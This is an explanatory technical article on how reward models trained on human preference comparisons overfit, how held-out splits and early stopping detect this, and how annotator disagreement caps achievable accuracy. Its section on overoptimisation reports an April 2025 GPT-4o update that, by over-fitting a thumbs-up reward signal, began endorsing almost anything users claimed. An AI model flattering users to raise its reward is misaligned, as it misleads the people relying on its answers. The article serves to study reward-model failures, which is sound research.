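# Overfitting and generalisation of reward models trained on preference data, and how held-out validation and early stopping deal with them

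## What is a reward model, and what does it mean for one to overfit?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, which should be higher for better responses. Developers of language models use one for tasks where no program can check the answer, such as writing a summary. People can usually say which of two summaries they prefer, even when they cannot write down a rule for scoring them, so developers collect these preferences and train the network to predict them. The trained network can then score far more responses than people could read.

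Roughly, a reward model overfits when it fits the choices in its training data without learning what the people who made them cared about. This can happen because the network is large and the number of choices is finite. The model's scores on new responses will then mislead anyone who relies on them.

The wider method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as one part of post-training, the work developers do on a language model after it has learned to predict text. The other parts are training on example answers and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify.

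### From prompts to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail OpenAI's recipe for its InstructGPT models, one of the recipes that Lambert treats as canonical. The reward model's training data started from about 33,000 prompts, some written by customers and some by contractors. Language models wrote several responses to each prompt, and a contractor ranked between four and nine of them in one sitting. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label that records which response the annotator preferred. The annotators here were people, though a model can also do the job.

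Ouyang and colleagues built their reward model from a language model with 6 billion parameters that they had already trained on example answers. They removed its final layer, which predicts the next word, and trained the network to output a single number instead. Because the network starts out able to process language, it only has to learn from the comparisons what annotators prefer.

Developers then use the scores in one of two ways. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the language model. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes a response, the reward model's score serves as the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. In both methods, the language model that writes the responses is called the policy.

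Both methods move the distribution of responses away from where it began, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the natural logarithm of each response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. It is measured in nats. Identical policies have a divergence of 0, and at 1 nat the new policy's responses are about 2.7 times as probable under it as under the old policy (on a geometric average). For best-of-N, the divergence depends only on N and equals log N − (N − 1)/N. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this formula to calculate the divergence in its best-of-N experiments. The formula gives 1.8 nats for the best of 16 responses, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10.0 for the best of 60,000, so the divergence grows slowly with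 N. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for a similar gain, and the paper warns against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. Most reinforcement learning implementations subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point.

### What training minimises

To get from choices to scores, one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response a positive strength, and the probability that an annotator prefers A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If the strength of a response is exp(r), where r is its reward, this becomes

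P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

which is the logistic function of the difference in reward.

The margin, m, is the reward model's score for the preferred response minus its score for the other. The model gives the recorded label a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−m)). The log loss of the comparison is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, or log(1 + exp(−m)), and training adjusts the network to reduce the average log loss.

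| Margin | Probability given to the label | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 5.007 |

A margin of 0 is equivalent to a coin toss. As the margin rises above 0, the loss keeps falling towards zero but never reaches it. As the margin falls below 0, the loss grows without limit, by roughly one unit for each unit of margin. One comparison with a margin of −5 adds as much loss as sixteen with a margin of 1. A reward model can therefore rank nine pairs in ten correctly and still have a worse log loss than a coin toss. For example, if all its margins are 8 or −8, its average loss is 0.80, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss.

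The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no probability. The two responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the added constant cancels even if it varies from prompt to prompt. This means the loss does not make a score of 3 on one prompt better than a score of 2 on another. Developers have to set the zero point themselves. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged 0, while Gao and colleagues shifted them so that the initial policy's responses did.

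### The sample and its source

A low training loss can be a sign of overfitting. Suppose that the true rewards in every pair differ by exactly 1 and that annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. The better response then wins 73.1% of the time, and the other 26.9% of labels go to the worse one. A reward model with exactly the right scores has an average loss of 0.582 on such data, and no other scores can give a lower average loss on new comparisons. A large network can still get a lower loss on the training comparisons, because the text of each pair is distinctive enough for the network to memorise its label, even when the label favours the worse response. Its training loss can approach zero while it learns nothing more about quality. Inflated margins increase the loss on new comparisons even if the ranking stays right. A reward model that scores every better response 5 higher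 instead of 1 has an expected loss of 1.35 on new comparisons, about twice the loss from giving each response a 50% chance of winning.

The training loss is the average loss over the comparisons in the training sample. The expected loss is the average over all the comparisons that the same source could have produced, with the same kinds of prompts, the same models writing the responses and the same pool of annotators. Developers want a low expected loss, but training minimises the training loss. Because training chooses the parameters to fit the sample, the training loss is nearly always lower than the expected loss.

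To estimate how well a reward model will do on new data, developers keep some comparisons out of training and measure the loss on those. If they also use these comparisons to choose among models or decide when to stop training, the chosen model's score becomes too optimistic, though much less so than its score on the training data, because it may have scored best partly by luck. Developers therefore usually divide the data into a training set, a validation set for making these choices, and a test set used only to report the result.

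Related comparisons have to stay on the same side of the split between training and held-out data. A random split would put pairs from the same ranking on both sides, and a reward model could then score well on the held-out pairs by recognising responses from training. Ouyang and colleagues split their prompts by customer, so the validation and test sets contained no prompts from customers in the training set. They also removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt.

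In the strict sense, a reward model overfits when it improves on the training comparisons but gets worse on new comparisons from the same source. This can happen within a single pass through the data, as Ouyang and colleagues found when they shuffled all their comparisons into one dataset. Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight comparisons, so the model was in effect training on the same material repeatedly. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons from each ranking together, which considerably improved both accuracy and log loss on the validation set. According to Lambert, most developers now make only one pass through the comparisons anyway.

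### Three different failures

Overfitting is easy to confuse with two other ways in which a reward model can let its users down.

One is failure under distribution shift, where the reward model does well on new comparisons from its own source but badly on other kinds of prompts, responses or annotators. Ouyang and colleagues measured the effect of a mild shift. They divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on the labels of four groups, and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy fell from 72.4% on annotators from the training groups to 69.6% on the group left out, even though all five groups had passed the same screening and worked from the same instructions.

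The other is overoptimisation, which means raising the reward model's score past the point where true quality stops improving or starts to fall. In *Lecture 9* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting by what the two diverging numbers measure. In overfitting, accuracy rises on the training data and falls on held-out data, and both numbers measure the same task. In overoptimisation, the score rises even on held-out prompts, but it measures true quality only imperfectly. The two problems also affect different models, since the reward model overfits its comparisons and the policy overoptimises the reward model. The lecture's main example is an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and during reinforcement learning this signal outweighed the others. The model began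 to endorse almost anything a user claimed. The update did well on offline benchmarks and test users preferred it, but OpenAI withdrew it within days.

Lambert's conclusion that overoptimisation is a problem of measurement and not of generalisation is right about how to recognise it but slightly oversimplifies its causes. The same lecture lists the errors behind overoptimisation, using a list from John Schulman, a co-author of the Gao paper. One of them is estimation error, meaning that the reward model has overfitted its training set. Gao and colleagues go further and treat overfitting as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In overfitting, the measure is the average loss on a finite sample, which becomes a target during training.

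A shortage of data can contribute to all three failures. It makes overfitting more likely because a reward model can more easily fit a small set of comparisons using their chance features. It can also lead to failures under distribution shift, because many scoring rules agree on a finite sample but disagree outside it. Gao and colleagues give the example of training data in which the longer answer is always better. A reward model may reasonably learn from such data that longer is better without limit, and held-out comparisons from the same source will not reveal the error.

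Errors from limited training data and distribution shift both contribute to overoptimisation. Suppose a score equals true quality plus independent random error, with both normally distributed. Picking the highest-scoring response then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky error, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, a response that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better in true quality. A reward model trained on fewer comparisons tends to have larger errors, so less of each gain in score is real. Gao and colleagues point out that this mechanism alone would slow the improvement in quality but never reverse it. They attribute the reversal mainly to distribution shift caused by the optimisation, as the policy moves towards responses unlike any in the comparisons, where the link between score and quality weakens.

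More comparisons from the same source will therefore reduce both overfitting and the part of overoptimisation that comes from random error. They will not add kinds of text that the source never produces, or correct labels that do not reflect what people want. Such labels seem to have been much of the problem with the thumbs-up ratings.

### Measuring true quality with a gold model

Studying overoptimisation requires knowing the true quality of many responses at many stages of optimisation, and collecting that many human labels is very expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense with a simulation that later researchers have copied. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the true quality of responses. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the response with the higher gold score in each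 pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the other 10,000 to measure held-out loss. Then they optimised policies against a proxy and scored the results with both models. The proxy stands in for an ordinary reward model, and the gold model for the human annotators. Because gold scores need no human labelling, the researchers could check at every stage whether a rise in the proxy's score was a real gain.

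The design is still used, now at a larger scale. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and used each response in at most one pair. This gave up to 300,000 comparisons and avoided the repetition that had caused problems for Ouyang and colleagues. They studied how the amount of data limits the optimisation a proxy can withstand.

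The gold model stands in for human judgement, so the experiment can't detect the gold model's own errors. If it scores long answers too highly, the experiment counts long answers as better. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that the simulation captures the gap between the proxy and the labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people intend. The gold labels are also unusually consistent. Ouyang's annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, whereas a gold model that always labels its higher-scoring answer as better gives the same label every time. Aouad and colleagues partly addressed this by drawing labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model in some experiments. Gao and colleagues also worry that the gold and proxy models, both being reward models, may share mistakes that a reward model and a person would not.

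In the same lecture, Lambert describes a variant that researchers at Anthropic tried with real preference data and no gold model. They split the data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, optimised a policy against one and scored it with both. But the two reward models will share any bias in the data, so a gap between their scores can reveal errors specific to one half but not errors common to both.

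## How does a reward model come to memorise its comparisons?

Training changes a reward model's parameters in small steps, and every comparison in the training set pulls on them. The strength of a comparison's pull on its margin is the size of the log loss's slope, which equals one minus the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. The pull is 0.993 at a margin of −5, 0.5 at 0 and 0.007 at 5. It weakens as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so a larger margin always lowers the loss, even when the model is already nearly certain of the label.

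Only disagreement between labels can stop the margin from growing. If 1,000 annotators compare the same two responses and 731 prefer A, the loss is lowest at a margin of log(731/269), which is 1.0. A larger margin would raise the loss on the 269 labels for B by more than it would lower the loss on the 731 for A. But if only one annotator compares the two responses, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, however large it gets. Developers usually collect a single label for each pair, so most pairs in a preference dataset are like this.

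Other comparisons limit the margins for a while, because all the comparisons act on the same parameters. Suppose a hundred comparisons each pair a response that answers the question with one that dodges it, and annotators preferred the answer in ninety. A network that can use only this feature will settle at a margin of log 9, or about 2.2, in favour of the answer. At that margin, each of the ninety comparisons pulls with a strength of 0.1 and each of the other ten pulls the opposite way with a strength of 0.9, so the two groups balance. To lower the loss further, the network has to distinguish the ten from the ninety.

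The ten prompts might all have asked for something dangerous, which would be a real difference from the rest. In that case, dodging was the better response and the network has learned something useful. But if the ten labels are mistakes, only details peculiar to each example, such as an unusual name or a typing error, separate them from the rest. Fitting the labels through such details is memorisation. It doesn't help with new comparisons, and because the ten labels no longer conflict with the others, all hundred margins can now grow.

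A small sample can also contain accidental patterns that run through several comparisons. In *Argumentative Reward Learning*, Ward, Belardinelli and Toni (2022) trained a reward model on 100 human preferences between paths through a maze. A map of the model's scores showed high rewards for moving down near the starting point. A policy trained on those rewards learned only to move down, even though the reward model predicted 80% of the preferences in a test set.

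### A pair seen once

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, reduce the problem to three options without text, each with a reward that training can set freely. The true reward is 1 for option 1 and 0 for options 2 and 3. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of options 1 and 2 but only one of options 1 and 3. The 1,000 labels put the fitted reward difference between options 1 and 2 close to its true value of 1, with a standard error of about 0.07.

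Option 1 should beat option 3 in 73% of comparisons, so there is a 27% chance that the single label favours option 3. If it does, the fitted reward of option 3 grows without limit relative to that of option 1, and anyone who picks the highest-scoring option gets one worth 0 instead of 1. If the label favours option 1, the difference grows without limit in the other direction. The ranking is then correct, but the model predicts that option 1 will win 100% of comparisons instead of 73%.

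Zhu and colleagues generalise the example in their Theorem 2.2. For any number of comparisons n above 500, there is a three-option problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the rewards that minimise the training loss have an expected loss that exceeds that of the true rewards by an arbitrarily large amount. In their construction, each comparison is between options 1 and 3 with probability 1/n, so the pair appears once per dataset on average. The pair appears exactly once with probability about 0.37, and its label is then wrong with probability 0.27, so the probability of both is roughly 0.10.

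The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The rewards have no upper limit, training runs to the minimum, and coverage is extremely uneven, with the rare pair becoming rarer as the dataset grows. If the frequencies of the pairs stay fixed as the data grows, the fitted rewards converge to the true ones, a standard result that Zhu and colleagues also state. They treat their example as a stand-in for problems with about as many unknown quantities as comparisons, and note that adding more options makes the probability of an arbitrarily large loss approach 1.

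This example relies on the margin becoming infinite. A margin with its own parameter grows only with the logarithm of the number of updates, so going from 5 to 10 takes more than a hundred times as many updates as going from 0 to 5. Suppose that training stops when option 3 scores 10 above option 1. New comparisons of this pair will have an average loss of 7.3 instead of 0.58. But they make up only one comparison in a thousand, so the overall expected loss rises by just 0.007, too little to notice on a held-out set. A policy that picks the highest score would still choose the wrong option every time. The example is therefore more convincing as a warning about optimisation than as an explanation of rising held-out loss. The held-out loss would rise noticeably only if the same error occurred on many pairs, as it could in a text dataset where almost every pair appears once.

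Zhu and colleagues also trained real networks on prompts and responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They drew new labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, using the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true rewards. Reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters all began to overfit after one or two epochs of ordinary training. Models trained with their alternative method, which gradually replaces the labels with the model's own predictions, did not overfit. This shows that the random noise in Bradley–Terry labels is enough to cause overfitting in a language model. Because they did not vary the coverage, the experiment doesn't establish their claim that uneven coverage is the root cause.

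### Repetition within a ranking

Annotators can rank several responses much faster than they can judge every pair separately, which is why OpenAI collected rankings for InstructGPT. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and each response appears in K − 1 of them. These pairs are largely redundant. In a ranking of nine responses, the labels of the eight pairs of adjacent responses determine the labels of the other 28.

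This redundancy explains the overfitting that Ouyang and colleagues saw when they shuffled the pairs. In a ranking of nine, the top response wins all eight of its comparisons and the bottom one loses all eight. Shuffling spreads these comparisons across the pass, so a response can contribute to eight separate updates. After the first few, the network can lower the loss by recognising the text instead of judging its quality. Ouyang and colleagues found that their model tended to overfit after one epoch, and they reasoned that repeating material within an epoch would have the same effect.

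Their remedy is to treat all the pairs from a ranking as a single batch element. The network scores each of the nine responses once, computes all 36 margins from those scores, and averages the 36 losses before it updates its parameters, so it never scores a response again after learning from it. Averaging also gives a prompt with 36 pairs the same weight as a prompt with six. Grouping the pairs saves computation too, because the network runs nine times per ranking instead of 36.

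Ouyang and colleagues give no figures for the resulting improvement on the validation set. The remedy also reduces the number of updates and changes the weight of each prompt, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from removing the repetition, though repetition is still the most plausible explanation.

### Flipping labels on purpose

Researchers can study memorisation by flipping some of the training labels at random. If they flip fewer than half, the better response still wins most of the time, so a reward model that learns only from features shared by many comparisons should keep most of its accuracy, but its margins should shrink. For a pair on which annotators would otherwise be unanimous, the margin with the lowest expected loss falls to 2.2 with 10% of the labels flipped, to 0.85 with 30% and to 0 with 50%. A model that memorises should instead fit the flipped labels, reach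 large margins on them, and do worse on held-out comparisons.

Most published results look like learning from shared features. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), across several datasets and sizes of reward model, accuracy hardly changed until 30–40% of the labels were flipped, while the predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found much the same on HH-RLHF with two newer networks. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The smaller network, a DeBERTa model with 86 million parameters, stayed above 61% accuracy with up to 30% of the labels flipped and fell to chance at 50%. Its average margin was much more sensitive and had halved by the time Wu flipped about 16% of the labels.

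Wu's larger network, a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, did not lose half of its margin until about 33% of the labels were flipped. It should have done so by 25%, because flipping a quarter of the labels halves the distance of every true probability from 0.5, and the best margins shrink at least as much. So Gemma seems to have been more confident on noisy data than the labels justified, as one might expect if the larger network had fitted some of the flipped labels. But the estimate comes from a curve fitted to three training runs per noise level, so I would not put much weight on it.

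Reward models can still score well above chance after longer training on noisy labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models trained for five epochs with half of their labels replaced by arbitrary ones scored 75.7% on RewardBench, a public test for reward models, compared with 84.3% without added noise. An arbitrary label is right about half the time, so this is equivalent to flipping roughly a quarter of the labels. When all the labels were arbitrary, the score was 53.2%, close to chance.

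*PaTaRM* (2025) comes closer to describing memorisation. It reports that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted the noisy labels, but that its best performance declined steadily as the noise increased and fell to chance when half of the labels were flipped. At that point the labels carry no information about which response is better, so no model that learns only from them can beat chance. This is enough to explain the collapse, and it is simpler than the paper's explanation, which is that a model with a single score has to fit contradictory labels.

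Random flips are probably the mildest kind of label noise. Wu also flipped 30% of the labels selectively. Flipping the pairs with the smallest margins reversed 40% of DeBERTa's preferences, nearly as many as flipping half of all labels at random, while flipping those with the largest margins reversed 23%. When errors are concentrated on one kind of pair, a network can learn them as a general rule without memorising anything. Human errors may well be concentrated on close calls, since these are the easiest to get wrong. People also hold their choices surprisingly weakly. In another experiment, Wu showed 50 annotators the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it, four times each, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps.

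### What happens to the training labels

Held-out accuracy can't show whether a network has also fitted its flipped labels. Researchers have to check the training comparisons themselves, and there is little direct evidence of this kind, especially for large reward models. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) said they knew of no earlier study of memorisation in reward models.

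In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, presenting the same data in a different order each time, and averaged the models' margins on each comparison. For about a quarter of the training comparisons the average margin was negative, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher, even though they had trained on the opposite label. Ordinary training had therefore not made the models memorise every comparison.

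Many of the labels that were hard for the models to fit were probably wrong. Wang and colleagues sorted the validation comparisons by average margin and asked GPT-4 to label them again. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 96% of the 500 comparisons with the highest margins, but on only 16% of the 500 with the lowest. The team also trained new reward models on different tenths of the training data. Models trained on the two tenths with the lowest margins did worse than guessing on the validation set, and flipping the labels of those comparisons fixed this. The wrong labels therefore shared a simple pattern, with the worse response marked as better, and a network trained only on such labels can learn that reversed rule. When they are mixed with a majority of correct labels, they become exceptions that a network can fit only by memorising them.

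A reward model can overfit even without wrong labels. When Wang and colleagues trained only on the tenth of the data with the highest margins, where the labels were presumably cleanest, the training loss quickly fell to about zero while the validation loss rose. They think the network had picked up superficial patterns. The same curves would appear if the model's margins kept growing during training, because a few confident mistakes on the validation set add a lot to the loss.

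Wang and colleagues' results on the full dataset are harder to interpret. The ordinary reward model's performance on the original validation labels peaked at around 4,500 steps and then declined, which they attribute to overfitting to noise. But it did better on those labels than the models trained on cleaned data, and memorising random mistakes could not have helped it on comparisons it had never seen. Either some of the "noise" was a pattern the annotators shared, or the cleaning had damaged some correct labels.

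Verhoeven and colleagues measured memorisation more directly. They used two datasets of conversations rated by the users who took part in them: PRISM, with about 58,000 pairs, and the English part of Community Alignment, with about 137,000. For each dataset, they trained the same reward model on 25 overlapping subsets, so that each pair was in the training data 20 times and held out five times. A pair's memorisation score is the average probability that models trained on the pair gave to its label, minus the average for models not trained on it. If those averages are 0.95 and 0.55, the score is 0.40.

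Most pairs had a high probability in both conditions, and few had high memorisation scores. This is reassuring, particularly because Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three epochs to bring out memorisation, although validation results were best after one. The memorised pairs included exceptions to the models' general tendencies. In PRISM, for example, these were pairs in which users had preferred a very short response to a longer one, or a refusal to compliance. This fits the account that models memorise the comparisons that a general rule gets wrong.

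More surprisingly, the best predictor of memorisation was the strength of the user's preference. The stronger the preference, the more confidently the models predicted the label after training on it, but their predictions for held-out pairs barely improved except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because they think a reward model should learn obvious cases as general rules and save memorisation for close calls. Their explanation is that larger margins on easy pairs are a safe way to reduce the training loss. This matches what Wang and colleagues saw on their strongest preferences. The effect on PRISM may come partly from the training objective, which used the strength of each preference. But the objective for Community Alignment did not, and preference strength was still a dominant predictor.

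These reward models were small, with 1 billion parameters, and were trained with LoRA, which adjusted only an added set of parameters equal to about 2% of that number. Earlier studies found that language models trained with such methods memorise less than those trained in full. Verhoeven and colleagues repeated a smaller version of the experiment with 3 billion parameters and found slightly more memorisation and little improvement on unseen pairs, but they draw no conclusions about models above 10 billion.

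The evidence for larger systems comes mostly from developers' remarks. Cohere's technical report *Command A* (2025) describes reward models that memorised heavily and whose performance collapsed during a second epoch on the same data. Cohere trained its reward model in two stages on different data. In the second stage, it gave its most trusted labels a target probability of 0.999 instead of 1, so the best margin for such a pair is 6.9 rather than infinite.

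## How is accuracy on held-out comparisons measured, and how high can it go?

Held-out accuracy is the share of comparisons outside the training set on which a reward model scores the preferred response higher. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, define it for a set S of such comparisons, each with a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. The accuracy of a reward model r is

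acc(r) = (1/|S|) × Σ ( 1[r(x, y⁺) > r(x, y⁻)] + ½ × 1[r(x, y⁺) = r(x, y⁻)] ),

where the sum runs over S, and 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't. A correct ranking earns one point, a tie earns half a point and a wrong ranking earns nothing. Half a point is what a guess would earn on average, so a reward model that gives every response the same score gets 50%. Exact ties are rare when the scores have many decimal places, but they become common if the computer rounds the scores or the model gives whole marks out of ten.

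Some tests use more than two responses, which changes the accuracy expected from guessing. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly presents one correct response with three incorrect ones, and the reward model must score the correct one highest, so guessing gets 25%. In a separate subset of questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", the model should score every right answer above every wrong one, with a gap larger than the spread among the right answers.

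### What the split has to keep apart

If a developer splits individual pairs at random, the held-out set contains very little that is new to the model. With rankings of nine responses and a tenth of the pairs held out, both responses in a held-out pair will almost certainly appear in training too, each in about six other pairs. The training labels may already determine the held-out label.

Conversations can also leak held-out labels into the training set. In the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the annotator picks one of two responses and the conversation continues from the chosen one, typically for about four comparisons. The prompt of a later comparison therefore contains the preferred response from an earlier one. If the later comparison is in the training set and the earlier one is held out, the training text shows which held-out response was preferred.

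Ouyang and colleagues split the data by customer, which avoids overlaps of this kind as long as each ranking or conversation belongs to one customer. This also keeps many near-duplicates on the same side of the split, since people tend to reuse their own templates. Ouyang and colleagues' check for prompts with a long shared opening would miss a template whose first words vary. They also limited each customer to 200 prompts so that a few heavy users could not dominate the data.

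Even this split leaves the same annotators on both sides. In the test on held-out groups of annotators, that overlap raised accuracy by 2.8 points. The two accuracies have error ranges of 0.4 and 0.9 points, based on three training runs per group. Even if these ranges are single standard errors, the gap is nearly three times its own standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. A few points of an ordinary held-out score can therefore come from learning the habits of particular annotators. Those points matter only if the reward model will keep predicting the same annotators' choices.

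A split that separates both customers and annotators uses up a lot of data. If a developer holds out a fifth of each, and annotators see prompts from all customers equally, only 4% of the comparisons have both a held-out customer and a held-out annotator. Another 64% have neither and can be used for training. The remaining 32% have one but not the other, and have to be discarded or used for a weaker test.

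### How precise the score is

A held-out set is a sample, so a different set of comparisons would give a slightly different accuracy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats test items as random draws from a much larger population. If the draws are independent, the standard error of an accuracy *a* measured on *n* items is √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*). For an accuracy of 70% on 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/1000), or 1.45 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 67.2% to 72.8%. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 percentage points would take 8,400 comparisons.

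Scores on small subsets are much noisier. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, but only 160 test following precise instructions, and a score of 40% on those has a standard error of almost 4 points. The overall score is an unweighted average of the six subset scores, so the three smallest subsets have as much influence as the three largest. For a model that scores about 76% overall, the standard error of that score is roughly 1.1 points (treating the score for questions with several right answers as an ordinary accuracy).

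The formula assumes independent items, and pairs that share a prompt aren't independent. A reward model that misinterprets a prompt will probably get several of its pairs wrong, so ten pairs from one prompt contain less information than ten pairs from ten prompts. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlation between scores within each group. On MGSM, a mathematics test that repeats each of 250 questions in ten languages, clustering raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, clustering tripled the standard error.

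Neither test involves reward models, but MGSM suggests how large the problem could be. If pairs that share a prompt were as correlated as MGSM's translations of the same question, 1,000 comparisons in groups of ten would have a standard error of 2.7 points, and would give as precise an estimate as about 280 independent comparisons. In the extreme case, where a model gets all the pairs from a prompt right or all of them wrong, they would give only as precise an estimate as 100.

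Testing two reward models on the same comparisons removes much of the noise from the difference in their accuracy, because some comparisons are hard for both. Suppose both models rank 640 of 1,000 comparisons correctly, only the first gets another 90 right, only the second gets another 60 right, and both get the remaining 210 wrong. Their accuracies are 73% and 70%, and only the 150 comparisons on which they differ help show which is better. The 3-point difference has a standard error of 1.2 points, so it is fairly strong evidence for the first model. If the developer had tested each model on a separate set of 1,000 comparisons, the standard error would have been 2.0 points, and the same difference could easily have been luck.

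Training also adds noise to measured accuracy. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise that comes from the choice of questions from the noise in a model's answers. An ordinary reward model has almost none of the second kind, because it gives a response the same score every time. But training it again with a different random seed produces a slightly different model, and an error bar calculated from one model's test results leaves out this variation. Showing that one training method beats another therefore requires several training runs of each, as in Ouyang and colleagues' experiment with annotator groups.

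### The ceiling set by disagreement

Annotators often disagree about the same pair of responses, so no reward model can match them all. If a share p of annotators would prefer response A, a reward model is most accurate when it predicts the majority's choice, which matches the label of a randomly chosen annotator with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. The average of this probability over all pairs is the highest possible accuracy. Two randomly chosen annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Developers usually know only the average of this agreement rate over all pairs, which was 72.6% for Ouyang and colleagues' annotators.

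Suppose first that every pair has a better response and that each annotator independently picks it with the same probability q. Then q² + (1 − q)² = 0.726, which gives

q = (1 + √(2 × 0.726 − 1)) / 2 = 0.836.

A perfect reward model would match 83.6% of the labels. It would miss the rest because the annotators had made mistakes.

Now suppose that annotators are unanimous on 45.2% of pairs and choose by coin flip on the other 54.8%. Two annotators again agree on 72.6% of pairs, since two coin flips match half the time. But a reward model can also match a coin flip only half the time, so its best possible accuracy is 72.6% too.

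These are the two extremes. Let d be the majority's lead on a pair, so that d is 0 for an even split and 1 for unanimity. The agreement rate is (1 + the average of d²)/2 and the ceiling is (1 + the average of d)/2. Because d lies between 0 and 1, its average is at least the average of d² and at most the square root of the average of d². All other patterns of disagreement therefore give ceilings between 72.6% and 83.6%. In the middle row of the table, annotators split evenly on 30% of pairs and 90 to 10 on the rest.

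| Pattern of disagreement | Agreement between two annotators | Best accuracy against one label | Best accuracy against the majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same error rate on every pair | 72.6% | 83.6% | 96.6% |
| 30% coin flips, the rest 90 to 10 | 72.4% | 78.0% | 84.4% |
| 54.8% coin flips, the rest unanimous | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% |

Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the preferences of annotators from their training data with 72.4% accuracy. If annotators agreed as often on the test comparisons as they did where agreement was measured, this accuracy could be anywhere from almost exactly at the ceiling to 11 points below it. The measured agreement rate is uncertain by 1.5 points either way, which widens the range of possible ceilings to 71–85%.

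A reward model that matches the agreement rate between people can still improve, unless their disagreements are all coin flips. If annotators make independent mistakes, one annotator predicts another's choice poorly because either can be wrong, whereas an error-free reward model mispredicts a choice only when the person choosing is wrong. The model can therefore beat the human agreement rate by a wide margin, even if its judgement is no better than that of the annotators' majority.

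Evidence on why people disagree suggests that the equal-error case is too optimistic. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets with several labels per pair. After setting aside cases where the annotators saw only slight differences, they found disagreement in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They examined samples by hand and attributed most of the disagreement to taste or ambiguity. Length was a factor in about 40% of cases, and about 20% of the prompts had more than one reasonable interpretation. Such disagreement is concentrated on particular pairs, which lowers the maximum achievable accuracy. But a difference in taste need not split people evenly, so the coin-flip case is probably too pessimistic.

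Where people differ in taste, the ceiling also depends on what information the reward model receives. The calculation assumes that a response gets the same score whoever is judging. A model that also received information about the judge could exceed this ceiling, for example by predicting which judges prefer short answers.

Collecting more labels for each comparison can narrow the range, but three are too few. *TripScore* (2025), which had people judge travel plans with three possible verdicts, assumed equal error rates and converted an agreement rate of 71.7% into a ceiling of 83.9%. To check this, it calculated how often three annotators should all agree, and the result was close to the observed 59.0%. With only two options, this check would succeed however the annotators behaved. When three annotators disagree, they must split two to one, so exactly one of the three pairs of annotators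 agrees. The rate of unanimity therefore depends only on the agreement rate, and is 58.9% in both of the extreme cases above. Five labels per comparison can distinguish the cases, since all five would agree on 41% of comparisons with equal error rates and 49% with coin flips. Using the majority of five as the test label separates the cases further, as the last column of the table shows.

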